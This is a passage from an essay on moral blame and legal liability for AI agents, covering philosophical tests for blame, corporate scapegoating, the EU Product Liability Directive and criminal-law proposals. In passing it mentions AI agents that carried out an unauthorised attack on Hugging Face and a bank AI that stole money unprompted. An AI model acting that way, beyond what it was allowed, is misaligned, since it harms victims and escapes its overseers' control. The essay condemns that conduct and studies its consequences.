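People who blame an AI might instead be speaking figuratively. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we often predict a system's behaviour best by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he calls the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but has no human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Someone who takes this view can say that Hearth "decided" to ignore the email and mean only that no human chose that step.

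Such talk could still be harmful. Freire and colleagues think our descriptions of AI influence the roles we let it play in society. But human-like wording barely affected how people ranked the parties in the experiment with long texts about AI, which is somewhat reassuring. Many raters may also mean what they say literally. When Stuart and Kneer offered people more cautious ways to describe what a robot knew, people didn't prefer those.

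*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) argues that robots would be blameworthy if they responded to moral considerations and to criticism. According to the essay, engineers should want military robots to respond in this way and will eventually be able to build ones that do, and punishing such robots could have good effects. The essay replaces Sparrow's test of whether a robot can suffer with a test of whether it can respond to moral reasons.

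Responsiveness seems the better test for blame. We can blame a dictator who died long ago, although nobody can make him suffer. He was once able to suffer, as Sparrow could point out, but the blame seems fitting because he understood what he was doing. By this test, current systems are harder to rule out as targets of blame than the robots of 2007. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that it was unauthorised, and a few held back for ethical reasons. They could have been responding to moral reasons or only reproducing how people write about such situations. Until researchers can tell which, it is reasonable to call the agents' conduct wrong but premature to say that they deserve blame.

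The bank AI's 74 points are therefore defensible as a judgment that it did something seriously wrong without being told to, but much harder to defend as a measure of what it deserves.

### Can companies hide behind the machine?

Danaher points out that companies might have a reason to make machines that attract blame. He cites experiments in which people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing, and more responsible if it looked human. A manufacturer that wanted to protect itself could therefore build a robot that looks human and doesn't explain its actions. Similarly, a company could give an AI agent a name and a personality, then blame the agent after an accident.

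The experiments give only limited support to the fear that blaming an AI shields its developer. In the hiring and hospital cases, blaming the AI didn't reduce the blame people placed on the developer. People also blamed a careless developer heavily when they knew it had been careless, but the danger is that they won't know. A company that describes an incident as its model's decision gives the public something else to blame, and may discourage them from asking about its tests.

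California bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, so courts can assess a defendant's liability without settling whether the AI is really to blame. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, finds holding AI agents themselves responsible for crimes unsatisfying on practical grounds.

### What current law does about the gap

Matthias's problem arises in negligence law because victims generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* reported in August 2026 that the question had no clear legal answer. Rossini, writing in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* on 2 December, still sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models.

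The EU partly avoids the problem with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was at fault. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's robot dog would clearly be such a product.

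The directive still doesn't cover many losses of control. The tenant of flat 12 could claim for hypothermia, but the bank's customers probably couldn't claim for stolen money, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, since only people can, not companies. Foreseeability also returns as a defence, because unless a member state has removed it, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

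Criminal law is harder to adapt. Krook considers a case much like the bank theft, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and it commits a crime. The agent can't have criminal intent, and the user had none. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and creating strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. This would give prosecutors someone to charge, but it would also expose people to punishment who intended no crime and may have been only slightly careless. Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies more to these proposals than to a law that only makes companies pay.

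Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain suggest treating AI systems as medieval English law treated dogs and their wild relatives, according to how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. As Farrar explains, a city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and an AI that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, whose owner needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox, which society mostly tolerates, and a dangerous agent that no one controls or answers for is like a wolf.

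Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents seem more like pit bulls that had got out of the yard. Although they were out of control, everyone knew whose they were, and California was able to sue OpenAI. The distinction matters because an owner who could avoid liability by losing control of a dangerous animal would have less reason to keep it contained.

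### Should the law follow what people think?

The case for following lay judgment is that law depends on public trust. Danaher describes Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban's view that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about wrongdoing and punishment. If the law departs too far from these, people may stop respecting it or punish wrongdoers themselves. *In the loop, out of sync* similarly warns that people may see unintuitive rules about responsibility for AI as arbitrary and be less willing to follow them.

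Its two experiments, with 780 participants, show where such a clash could arise. They concern a hospital AI that wrongly gives a patient low priority, after which the patient dies. Regulators often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each decision, and one "on the loop", who steps in only when necessary. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital's board were very similar in both cases. The ratings differed significantly only when no human had control once the system was running. A law that made a nurse liable when in the loop but not when on the loop would therefore puzzle many people.

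The second experiment is a reason for caution. It also varied whether the system met the standard of meaningful human control proposed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their blame of the nurse hardly changed. A court that copied their judgment could be unfair to the nurse, who had to work with the result of a failure higher up.

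Critics of Robinson and Kurzban argue that intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change, so the law can help shape them. Kraaijeveld would add that some of these intuitions don't deserve to be followed. The attacks on Waymo's vans show what retribution can look like when people act on their anger, and a verdict shouldn't be based on blame that depends on whether a robot has a human shape.

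Lay judgment deserves different weight in rules about compensation and rules about punishment. Compensation rules don't have to match whom people blame, provided lawmakers can explain them, for example by pointing out that the developer is best able to prevent the harm and insure against it. Most people already expect developers to pay more than users, so rules that require this are unlikely to cause outrage. Rules about punishment need more protection from public opinion, because people most want a culprit after terrible harms, including those that were nobody's fault.

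Surveys are also useful where a legal test refers to ordinary expectations. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect". A survey can show what people expect from an AI agent, though a court must still decide what they are entitled to expect.

### How much a model's verdict counts

A language model's verdict is weaker moral evidence than its confident tone suggests. Suppose a model names the company in 90% of the cases where the company is responsible, but also in 75% of those where it isn't, because the texts it was trained on usually blame companies. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the company was responsible should then raise their estimate only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.75), or about 55%. A second model trained on similar texts would add very little. Nobody knows these percentages for any actual model, because there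 is no agreed list of correct answers to check its verdicts against.

There are also specific reasons to distrust a language model's verdicts in cases about AI. The model's developer may have trained it in how to talk about AI, and may be one of the parties whose responsibility is being judged. Asking for the explanation before the verdict can change the verdict, which makes it harder to trust.

However, a model can disagree with people and still be right. In the kidney study, models largely excused patients who could not easily have known the risks, while people hardly did. Anyone who accepts Matthias's first step, that responsibility requires knowledge, should think the models were closer to the truth. But that conclusion rests on the argument about knowledge, whose strength doesn't depend on whether models agree with it.

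The considerations in a model's answer are therefore more useful than its verdict. If the answer mentions that Norvane had seen the fault in its own tests, readers can check this in the story and decide how much it matters.
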